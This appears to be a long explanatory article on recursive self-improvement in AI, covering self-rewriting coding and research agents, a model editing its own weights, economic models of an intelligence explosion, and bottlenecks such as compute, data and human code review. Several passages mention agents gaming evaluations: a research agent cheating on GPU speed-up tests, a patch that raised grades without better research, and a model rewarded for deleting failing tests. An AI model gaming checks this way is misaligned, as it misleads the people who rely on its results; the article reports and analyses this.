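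*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes Good and points out that the intelligence explosion may not follow, because improvements can become harder to find. Suppose a machine takes 12 months to design a successor that works twice as fast. If the next design takes three times as much work, the successor needs 18 months, so progress slows even though each machine is better than the last. If the next design takes only 1.5 times as much work, the successor needs nine months and progress speeds up.

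### What makes an improvement recursive

Definitions of "recursive self-improvement" vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues note that some would cover almost any technology, while others require AI to do all the work. For Good's argument, the system has to keep the improvement, and the improvement has to make the next one easier. Researchers can test the second condition by giving the old and new versions the same budget for improving a system and seeing which improves it more.

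A language model often answers a hard question better if it first writes out more of its reasoning. But this doesn't change the model itself, so none of the reasoning carries over to later conversations.

An online shop might retrain its product recommender every night on the day's clicks and keep the better version. But a better recommender doesn't improve the script that retrains it. Better recommendations may bring in more customers and therefore more data, which helps a little, but if that counted as self-improvement, almost any successful product would improve itself.

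A laboratory can meet both conditions if its researchers use its own model. It keeps the better training methods they find, and the model trained with those methods helps them find more. METR judges that AI has become the main reason for Anthropic's faster progress, which is evidence that this is already happening. Recursion doesn't require a machine working alone, since people still choose and approve the work.

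*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement, and sorts the systems by what gets improved and how much people remain involved. According to *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), researchers who work on software agents now use "recursive self-improvement" for loops that change the program around a language model but not the model itself.

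### Agents that rewrite agents

The best-known system of this kind is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes on coding benchmarks instead.

Their system begins with one coding agent, which can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent studies the logs from its own tests, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. It doesn't have to score higher than its parent, because a weaker agent sometimes leads to a better one later.

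After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes the agents made to themselves included better editing tools and better ways of handling long histories.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent wrote every change, so earlier improvements could not help with later ones. The full system did better, which is fairly direct evidence that earlier improvements made later ones easier, at least for this kind of coding. But the system never changed its language model or the rule for picking which agent to modify. The researchers also assume that an agent better at repairing software is better at improving itself. That is plausible for writing the new code, but less so for deciding what to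 change.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a more direct result from Hyperagents, a system in which agents can also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. The researchers moved the evolved agents to a new subject, grading olympiad-level mathematics, and kept the improving procedure fixed. The procedure achieved an improvement of 0.630, while the original agent achieved none. In an earlier example, from 2021, learned optimisers (small models that adjust the parameters of other models) started from random values and trained one another, speeding up their own training as they improved.

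AIDE², by the company that developed AIDE, applies the idea to agents that do machine-learning research. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started from a simplified AIDE and had another agent rewrite its code. They ran each new version on a set of research tasks with a fixed budget and graded its results on data it could not access. If a version scored higher than all earlier ones, the agent rewrote that version next.

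In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. The 0.778 is the highest of many noisy grades, so it is probably a little too high, as with the best of 48 training scripts. The accepted code includes a patch that stops one failed test case from crashing a task's whole scoring script, which may have raised the grade without improving the research.

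Results on the four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection are therefore more convincing. The final agent equalled or beat the human-made one on all four. It switches between five strategies instead of always extending the best script, and it gives the language model a short summary instead of the whole history, which made some prompts about 50 times shorter. It also cheated less on 38 tests of GPU code, where the share of tests with a speed-up that mostly disappeared in real use fell from 55% to 32%.

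AIDE² keeps its improvements, but the same human-made agent wrote all 99 rewrites. To find out whether a better research agent is also better at improving agents, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. The best agent from the first 50 steps did the rewriting in three new runs, and the human-made agent did it in another three. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the evolved agent and 0.782 with the human-made one. The evolved agent got near its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-made one, but the researchers consider three runs each too few to draw a conclusion.

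An agent may also stop improving because the test can no longer distinguish better versions from worse ones. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) explains that improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish.

### A model that edits its own weights

The systems above do not change the language model itself. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) reports that a model changed its own weights, the numbers that training normally sets. The researchers gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open-weight model, a program for reading and changing its weights, along with its graded answers to practice mathematics problems. The model could test a change by running itself up to 20 times, but the program blocked ordinary training.

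In eight sessions that ended with a check on separate practice problems, the model withdrew its changes in five and submitted them in three. The best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it had not seen. This edit added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type, and fewer answers then reached the length limit before finishing. The base model had sometimes repeated the same sentence hundreds of times.

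Fan and colleagues also damaged a copy of the model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix with noise, after which the copy solved nothing. The undamaged model found the damaged matrix by spotting a weight 1,397 times the typical size, and capped the matrix's extreme values. This raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. The undamaged model also capped values in 19 other matrices, which made the repair worse. Capping values only in the damaged matrix would have raised accuracy to 55.0%.

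Every session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, although the paper emphasises that accuracy rose and never fell over the eight sessions. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the three edits gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points over the original model. Three unrelated results would appear in rising order by chance one time in six.

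Each edit stays in the model's weights, but nobody has tested whether an edited model is better at making the next edit. Fan and colleagues leave further rounds of editing to future work. Smaller models in the same family made no edit or broke themselves, which suggests that more capable models may be better at editing themselves. The Rio Times, whose article comes from an automated newsroom, had found no independent replication by 26 November.

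*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that some systems have, in limited settings, improved the way they find later improvements. No study has yet shown that this reliably makes progress faster and faster.

### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The argument that a whole laboratory could go through such an explosion has four premises:

1. AI can do the research that improves AI.
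2. More research effort produces better AI software.
3. Better software supplies more research effort.
4. The returns to research effort do not fall too fast.

So far, AI can do only part of the research. Agents do a lot of the engineering but are poor at choosing questions and judging results, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. If agents learn to do the rest, the amount of research could grow enormously. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, estimates that only tens of top researchers are behind today's biggest innovations, whereas a company could run thousands or millions of copies of an equally good AI. But if the agent has poor judgement, its copies might all pursue the same bad idea.

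There is strong evidence that research improves AI software. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year. It is harder to say how much of this drop came from research effort, because researchers also had more and more compute for experiments.

AI research is unusual because better AI software can add to the research effort, whereas a better battery doesn't help anyone design batteries. If AI software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many research agents. A cheaper training method doesn't have this effect, because it doesn't make the finished models cheaper to run, but the laboratory can use the savings to train a better model.

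Even if all this is true, each improvement may be so much harder to find than the last that the extra effort can't make up for it. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that the extra effort could be enough, even without more chips. Whether they are right depends on a condition that takes only a few lines to derive.

### When growth speeds up

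Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much it can do with a given amount of compute, and let R be research effort. Economists often assume that A grows at the rate

g = c · A^(−β) · R^λ

where c is a constant. β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 1, for example, each doubling of A halves the growth rate unless effort rises. λ measures how much more effort helps. It is 1 if twice the effort gives twice the growth, and lower if researchers often duplicate one another's work.

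For growth to stay steady, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so each doubling of research effort supports λ/β doublings of efficiency. This ratio, r, is called the returns to research effort.

Now suppose AI supplies all the effort and the number of chips is fixed. If software that is twice as efficient provides twice the effort, R is proportional to A, and

g ∝ A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as A rises only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r > 1. If r = 1, growth stays steady, and if r < 1, it slows down. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

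The table assumes that β = 1 and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | First five together | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 0.75 months | 23 months | 24 months |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 6.9 months | 46 months | 93 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 60 months | No limit |
| 0.7 | 14.8 months | 27.6 months | 95 months | No limit |

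The totals include the first doubling. With r = 2, successive doublings take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and together never take more than 24 months. With r = 0.7, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes 23% longer than the last.

r alone doesn't determine how fast growth speeds up. With β = 1, r = 2 requires λ = 2, which means that doubling the effort would make progress four times as fast. It is more natural to assume that λ = 1 and β = 0.5. This also gives r = 2, but all the doublings together then take 41 months instead of 24.

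### When people still do part of the research

If people still do some of the research and their number doesn't grow, r > 1 is no longer enough. Suppose AI does a share s of the tasks, all equally important, and effort follows the Cobb–Douglas formula that Kwa used for code and other work. Effort is then proportional to A^s, because better software speeds up only AI's share, and growth speeds up only if

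s × r > 1

For growth to accelerate, AI has to do more than 83% of the tasks if r = 1.2, and more than half if r = 2. The formula assumes that extra work by AI can partly make up for a shortage of human work. If it can't, effort stops growing once people are fully occupied with their own tasks, and the feedback stops however large r is.

A laboratory's progress can still speed up for a while when s × r is below 1. Suppose r is 1.2 and AI's share of tasks rises from 50% to 80% over two years. If AI does the newly automated tasks faster than people did, effort rises and progress speeds up during those two years. But s × r reaches only 0.96 (0.8 × 1.2), so growth slows again once the share stops rising. A doubling in the pace of progress, like the one METR estimates at Anthropic, could therefore be the start of self-sustaining growth or a temporary effect of automating more tasks.

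### Why the growth has to end

With r = 2, the model predicts an infinite number of doublings in 24 months, which is impossible. A program can't do useful work without any computation, so r must eventually fall. Practical limits would matter sooner. In the table's first row, the sixth doubling takes 11 days, while a frontier training run can take months. Eth and Davidson consider this problem and the high cost of experiments, but think there may be ways around both. For example, they note that better algorithms have also made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past.

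Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to come in spurts, because agents will be better at some parts of the work than others. If two algorithms each account for half the cost of training a model and agents can improve only one of them, Amdahl's law limits the total gain to a factor of 2. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. If the code that runs on a GPU already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed, agents can at most double that speed.

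Agents might also get much better at AI research without improving as much at other work. It is easy to check whether an algorithm has improved, so AI could advance very fast at such tasks while progress on vaguer ones stays slow. Good, by contrast, imagined a machine that was better than people at all intellectual work.

An explosion could still be harmful and important if r starts above 1. With r = 1.2, ten doublings would take less than six years and make AI software about a thousand times as efficient. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden therefore estimate the distance to the limits of software separately.

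### How large is r?

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys methods of estimating the returns to research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both this survey and Eth and Davidson's paper found that software progress would not speed up if the amount of research stayed the same. In the formula above, that means β is greater than zero.

This is consistent with Eth and Davidson's argument for an explosion, because improvements can become harder to find while r is still above 1, as long as effort grows with efficiency. Eth and Davidson think the historical evidence allows this. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* acknowledges that it draws heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues as Eth and Davidson's paper, so the two papers' agreement is not independent confirmation.

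Assuming steady growth, Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, both measured in logarithms. They assume that efficiency and effort have each tripled every year, so r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, exactly on the borderline for accelerating growth.

Other estimates of efficiency growth that they list would give very different results:

| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in efficiency | r, if effort triples every year |
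|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, the estimate they use | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All of training | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All of training, a later estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

Research effort is just as uncertain. It includes staff, compute for experiments and compute for agents. Laboratories rarely publish what they spend on each. Staff numbers at frontier laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year. If effort doubled every year instead of tripling, the middle estimate of r would rise from 1.0 to 1.6. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If this greatly increased total effort, r would be lower.

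Researchers also can't observe efficiency directly, so they usually attribute any improvement that growth in training compute doesn't explain to better algorithms. Some of those algorithms may work well only in very large training runs, in which case a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would gain less from new algorithms. All the estimates come from a time when people did nearly all the research, and agents might run into diminishing returns earlier or later than people do.

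### Is the feedback strong enough now?

AI doesn't yet supply all the research effort, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how much effort grows when models improve. They measure models on Epoch's capability index, the ECI. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

r × (growth in effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of growth in efficiency) > 1

Epoch's data suggest a value of about 6.5 for the last term, so each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. With r = 1, a gain of 4.5 points has to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

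The actual gain appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster, but in 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it seems to be getting stronger.

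The fourfold gain is probably too high, and effort also depends on compute, so the true figure is likely below 9%. But the 15% threshold is uncertain too. If r is 2.1, as the highest estimate in the table implies, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a 9% gain would be enough. The conclusion depends heavily on which estimate of efficiency growth is right.

METR's November figures allow a rough check that doesn't rely on staff reports of their productivity. Its central estimates imply that Anthropic is progressing at twice its earlier pace, and that without AI's additional help it would have progressed at 1.2 times that pace. Training compute had not begun to grow faster, so better software and data must explain the increase. If we count the earlier pace as 1 unit and assume software provided half of it, software now provides 1.5 units, compared with 0.7 without AI's additional help. On that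 assumption, AI has made software progress about 2.1 times as fast.

If progress is proportional to effort, and the models gained 14 to 28 ECI points (one to two years of progress at the industry's rate), effort grew by 3% to 6% per point. The feedback would have to be about three to six times stronger to reach the 15% threshold. Even METR's high estimate, a threefold acceleration, gives no more than 8% per point. METR's figures therefore support Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion, although an average over one or two years could obscure a recent increase in AI's contribution.

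Anthropic's informal polls suggest a much stronger effect. Staff reported about twice as large a gain from the newest internal model as from Claude Mythos 5. If those answers were accurate and the two models were less than 4.5 ECI points apart, the latest improvement would have met the condition for accelerating growth. The polls are weak evidence, but the result could change quickly if the next models do double researchers' output.

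Naam, who wrote before METR's assessment, estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to eventually improve itself without help, but doubts that this would lead to runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough. He points out that OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on only 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. An agent that had to complete ten such tasks in a row would succeed only 22% of the time if its errors were independent.

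A low success rate is a good reason to doubt that agents can soon run a laboratory alone, but it doesn't measure how strong the feedback is, because agents that often fail can still save researchers a lot of time when failures are easy to spot. The range calculated from METR's figures overlaps only the lower end of Naam's. OpenAI's agents have also improved since the period he looked at, which is another reason to prefer the lower end. Naam warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

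METR's report is less useful for determining the value of r. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI laboratories among the biggest unknowns. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of this growth, but Anthropic removed them from the public version.

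## Compute, data, time and human checking as limits

The condition r > 1 assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research on the same chips. Many people doubt this. Agents can supply ideas and code, but testing the ideas takes compute. If a laboratory's agents propose a thousand experiments a day and its chips can run only ten, another thousand proposals won't help much. Critics make similar objections about training data, the length of training runs and the hours people need for checking.

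### More researchers, the same chips

Economists use a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research effort as

F = (γ K^ρ + (1 − γ) L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where K is compute for experiments, L is the labour of people and AI together, and γ is the weight of compute. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which Kwa used for code and other work. Here it measures how easily labour can replace compute.

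Set K and L to 1 for today's laboratory and give them equal weight. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and with the chips fixed the formula becomes

F = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/L)

Ten times the labour raises research effort 1.8-fold and a hundred times raises it 1.98-fold. Even unlimited labour can't do more than double it, as in Amdahl's law for a project of which half never gets faster. Other values of σ give very different results:

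| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |

Whenever σ is below 1, the speed-up has a ceiling, but that ceiling can be high. A laboratory that did 16 times as much research on the same chips would change the field even if it then stopped speeding up. If agents duplicated enough of one another's work for λ to be 0.7, that 16-fold increase in research would speed up progress only 7-fold.

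σ matters even more for whether growth keeps accelerating. If σ is above 1, r > 1 is enough once AI can do all of a researcher's work. If σ is exactly 1 and the two inputs have equal weight, r has to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, growth can keep accelerating only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu consider such easier progress fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

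### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024, when chips became much cheaper relative to researchers. A company that can easily replace people with compute should respond by buying far more compute per employee. If compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages and the company doubles its compute per employee, σ is 1. If the company instead increases its compute per employee sixfold, σ is about 2.6.

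This method gave σ = 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes. But frontier models also grew enormously over those years, and an experiment has to be fairly close to the size of the real model to be informative. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried another version, in which K is the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, and got σ = −0.10. σ cannot be negative in their economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

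Both results can come from the same data. Suppose a laboratory's wages stay constant, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and the laboratory buys 100 times as much compute per researcher. It seems to replace people with compute readily, and σ is 2. But suppose its frontier model also needs 100 times as much compute as before. Then each researcher still has the same number of frontier experiments, and each experiment costs ten times as much. The laboratory hasn't cut back on experiments despite the higher price, so σ is 0.

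Neither estimate deserves much confidence. They rest on only 27 observations, one per company and year, and the researchers pieced together many of the wages from job postings and salary websites. They also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, the results would be unaffected, but a changing ratio could distort both. The distortion would be greater for the second estimate, because assuming a constant ratio there implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and that number is one of the two inputs whose effect the researchers wanted to measure.

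The second version has a better argument, though its data are worse. If the first version were correct, adding the size of training runs shouldn't have changed its answer, but the answer changed completely. METR's evidence from Anthropic can't show which version is right, because a doubled pace would match the ceiling in the table's first row only if Anthropic's chips had stayed fixed, and its training runs kept growing.

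### Getting more from each experiment

People who expect fast progress reply that a laboratory with abundant labour would use its chips better. Its agents could spend a week choosing which ten of a thousand possible experiments to run. They could also test ideas on smaller models. If a run that uses a thousandth of the compute predicts the full-size result, the laboratory can run a thousand small experiments with the compute needed for one full-size experiment.

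Whitfill and Wu's second version allows for small experiments, but a one-time reduction in their size doesn't remove the ceiling. If every experiment can be a thousand times smaller, the laboratory can run a thousand times as many, but adding researchers still eventually stops helping. To escape the limit, agents would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

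More efficient code also frees compute for experiments. AlphaEvolve, an agent from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut the training time of the company's language models by 1%, enough for about one extra run per hundred. Larger savings would allow more extra runs, unless the laboratory uses them to build a bigger frontier model. In that case the experiments have to grow too, and the laboratory can run no more of them than before.

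These replies make a low limit less likely. Agents budgeted poorly in the shadow evaluations, which shows that they don't yet choose experiments well, but also that better judgment could save a lot of compute.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Small experiments are useful only if what works in a small model also works in a large one. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They took a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and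 all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers of several sizes with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the curves to the training runs of 2023 gave a factor of 352. A change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data contributed another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, this change and the switch to transformers make up 88% of the gains the researchers could account for, and both bring larger gains in larger training runs.

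The figure of 352 is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, far fewer than any frontier model has, and it would change if the curves bend further up. The gains accounted for also come to 3,360-fold, well short of 22,000-fold. But the measured rise from 7.9 to 29 doesn't depend on the extrapolation, and it is enough to show that one number can't describe how good an algorithm is.

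This causes two problems for a laboratory with many agents and a fixed number of chips. First, its small experiments may undervalue the best ideas. The transformer would have passed such a test easily because of its 7.9-fold advantage, but an idea that helps only in large models might look worthless. Second, small experiments can give wrong answers. In 2020, researchers derived a rule for how much training data a model needs as it grows. Later work found that the rule gave too low a figure for large models, partly because it was based on small ones.

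The laboratory may also lack the compute to benefit from a good idea. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Improving A from 10 to 1,000 then adds nothing until the laboratory gets more chips.

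Cunningham and colleagues also offer the reply that laboratories may have found algorithms favouring large runs because they were planning larger runs every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers and their agents would look for methods that suit the chips they have. Past data can't show how many such methods exist, because training budgets grew about fourfold a year throughout the period. A frontier laboratory's present chips are also large scale by 2023 standards, so a fixed supply would not limit it to models as small as those in Gundlach's experiments.

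### Data that agents can't make for themselves

In mathematics, a model can write many problems, attempt them, keep the answers that a program confirms and train on those, all without human involvement. Naam expects superhuman AI in such fields because machines can generate unlimited training data and check it almost perfectly. Practice environments extend the idea to tasks with many steps. DeepMind's program AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing in such an environment.

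A retailer's agents can't learn about customers this way. They can write a million complaint emails, but only real customers' behavior shows which complaints come before a customer leaves, and the retailer has to wait three months for each answer. Medicine, management and much of engineering also depend on feedback from people or the physical world.

AI research itself may belong partly on this list. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that skills such as choosing a research direction or running an enormous computing cluster rely on unwritten knowledge. Companies could record experts at work, and Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating the job. He thinks that developers would still need months of recordings before they could begin, that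 the first attempt would fail, and that such delays would add several years to an intelligence explosion.

Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for frontier laboratories, says the work depends on scarce experts. To teach a model to resist malicious instructions hidden in the text it reads, his company needs people who are very good at writing such attacks. He warns that rushing produces "slop". McIntyre sells these environments, so he has a reason to stress how hard they are to build, but a result from AutoDataBench supports his claim, since some agents' search data did worse than random data.

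Tom Davidson disagrees and thinks AI could soon learn from far less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, a tiny fraction of what the self-driving company Waymo needed, so a much more efficient way of learning must exist. If agents found it, a small sample of human work might be enough to confirm that a model had learned a new field. Davidson also expects money to help. Developers' spending on outside data has grown to billions of dollars a year, and by some guesses they use 20% of their compute to generate data.

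The driving example is weaker than it seems, because a teenager has already spent years learning how objects and people move. It does show that the limit comes from today's learning methods and might not last. But finding a new learning method is open-ended research, which agents are still bad at. Meanwhile, Reed underrates a source of data the laboratories already have. Their researchers correct agents all day, and the logs record what an expert did when the agent went wrong. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much a model can learn about research judgment from these logs.

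The shortage of data therefore seems a stronger reason to doubt that AI will quickly become good at everything than to doubt faster progress in code and mathematics. Much of the engineering in AI research is coding, so agents could speed up that engineering considerably before they ran out of ways to learn.

### Waiting for the training run

A frontier training run takes weeks or months no matter how many agents are available. Suppose the research for a new model takes three months and the training takes another three. If agents make the research ten times as fast, the whole cycle falls from 6 months to 3.3, which is only 1.8 times as fast.

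Laboratories can overlap training runs, so they can finish models more often than the length of each run would suggest. A laboratory that starts a three-month run every month will finish one every month, but three runs have to share its chips at any time. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic completed the training runs of three internal models in July, August–September and September–October 2026, but those dates alone don't show how long each run took.

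For recursive self-improvement, the length of each run matters more than how often one finishes. A model can't help design its successor until its own training is finished. In the laboratory with overlapping three-month runs, a model that finishes at the end of March can help with the run that starts in April and finishes in June. The laboratory produces 12 models a year, but a chain in which each model helps design the next adds only four a year.

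A training method that needs a third of the compute could produce the same model in one month instead of three on the same chips. But competition may lead a laboratory to train for the full three months and use the extra compute to get a better model. Developers can also save time by using post-training to improve a finished model repeatedly, without pretraining a new one. In Anthropic's alignment experiment, each attempt took only half an hour on a small model.

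Some post-training is slow because the tasks themselves take a long time. Suppose a model is learning tasks that take it a day, and it has to finish one round of attempts before it can learn from them and begin the next. Sixty rounds then take sixty days. More chips allow more attempts in each round but don't shorten the rounds. Faster chips would shorten them. Training on shorter tasks would too, but it only helps if the skills carry over to longer ones.

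Training time limits how fast AI can speed up its own development, but it does little to prevent the acceleration measured so far. It rules out the most extreme forecasts, in which AI software doubles every few days, unless agents find a way to improve models without long training runs.

### Checking by people and by other agents

Checking also takes longer as agents produce more. Software teams already face this with pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reads before anyone merges them. Many teams now use AI to help review pull requests.

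*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed more than a thousand people who review code, only 1% of whom had no experience of AI review. It compared how hard respondents found the volume of reviews with how much they used AI for reviewing and how often they saw AI-written comments. The answers didn't support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty, though they don't rule out that it helps. Interviews suggested that people may start using AI for review because they already have too much to read, so the heaviest users could be the ones with the worst backlog.

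The survey also gives a reason why the saving may be small. One reviewer sometimes goes to the line of code that an AI comment refers to and reaches their own conclusion. This is sensible, but the person still reads the code, so the AI reviewer saves less time than it would if people didn't check its comments.

Suppose a team receives 1,000 changes a week, 50 of them with a serious fault. Its reviewers read every change and catch 80% of the faults, so 10 get through. Agents then raise output to 5,000 changes with 250 faults, but the reviewers can still read only 1,000. If they pick changes at random, they catch 40 faults and 210 get through.

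Now the team adds an AI reviewer that reads every change and catches 150 of the 250 faults (60%). It also sends people the 1,000 changes for which its confidence is lowest, and these contain 50 of the remaining 100 faults. People catch 40 of those 50. The number of faults that get through falls from 210 to 60, which is still six times as many as before the team used agents.

The example is optimistic because it assumes that the AI reviewer can identify where it is likely to be wrong. If the reviewer tends to miss the same faults as the agent that wrote the code, it may confidently approve the ones that people most need to see. At a laboratory, for example, a model trained in a practice environment that rewards deleting failing tests may later review other environments and fail to flag the same reward. Using a reviewer from another developer or running tests on the code could reduce this problem.

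A laboratory can't get more chips immediately, but it can reduce human review whenever it chooses, and a company that falls behind its rivals will be tempted to do so. More capable AI could also reduce the actual need for review. In the economic model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology both increases the AI research that each chip can support and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. By Amdahl's law, cutting people's share of the work from 20% to 10% doubles the maximum speed-up, while running more copies of the same AI doesn't change it.

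### No bottleneck in sight at Anthropic

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's assessment of such limits inside Anthropic. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this assessment because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

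METR's statement is narrower than the newsletter's summary that there are "no clear bottlenecks in the way". It covers one company for one year and doesn't list human checking or the length of training runs, and a limit can slow progress considerably without preventing it. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR found plenty of spare capacity or only that nothing would stop progress. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that development could by default accelerate further.

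The UK's AI Security Institute says in its *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, that the future pace of progress is uncertain and that there are reasons it could slow down as well as speed up. According to Inc. Russia, the institute's letter to the prime minister, published the same day, gives three reasons for a possible slowdown: a shortage of compute, a shortage of new training data, and AI's inability to interpret ambiguous results by itself. More chips and data could ease the first two. The agents in the shadow evaluations had trouble with the third even when they had money and GPU time left, so a larger budget alone probably won't fix it.

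## What the feedback implies for forecasts and oversight

Two forecasters can agree about today's models and still expect the same milestone two years apart, because one thinks these limits will hold and the other doesn't. Suppose both believe that an AI able to run a laboratory's research by itself is three years away at the pace of 2024 and 2025. METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as that. If the pace stays there, three years of progress take 18 months. Other assumptions give other dates:

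| Pace from now on, compared with the old one | Time for three years of progress |
|---|---|
| The same | 36 months |
| Twice as fast for a year, then 1.2 times | 22 months |
| Twice as fast throughout | 18 months |
| Twice as fast at first, doubling every year | 12 months |
| Twice as fast at first, doubling with each 1.5 years of progress | 10 months |

The pace of AI progress could double every year through hiring and buying chips, but if it doubles with each 1.5 years of progress (an illustrative figure), the cause is the models themselves, because better models speed up the research. If that rule held for 13 months, the pace would become infinite, so a forecaster who relies on such a rule has to say what will stop it and when.

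The initial speedup is also uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Even if the speedup stayed constant, three years of progress would take about 28 months at a factor of 1.3 and 12 months at a factor of 3.

### Dates in 2027 and 2028

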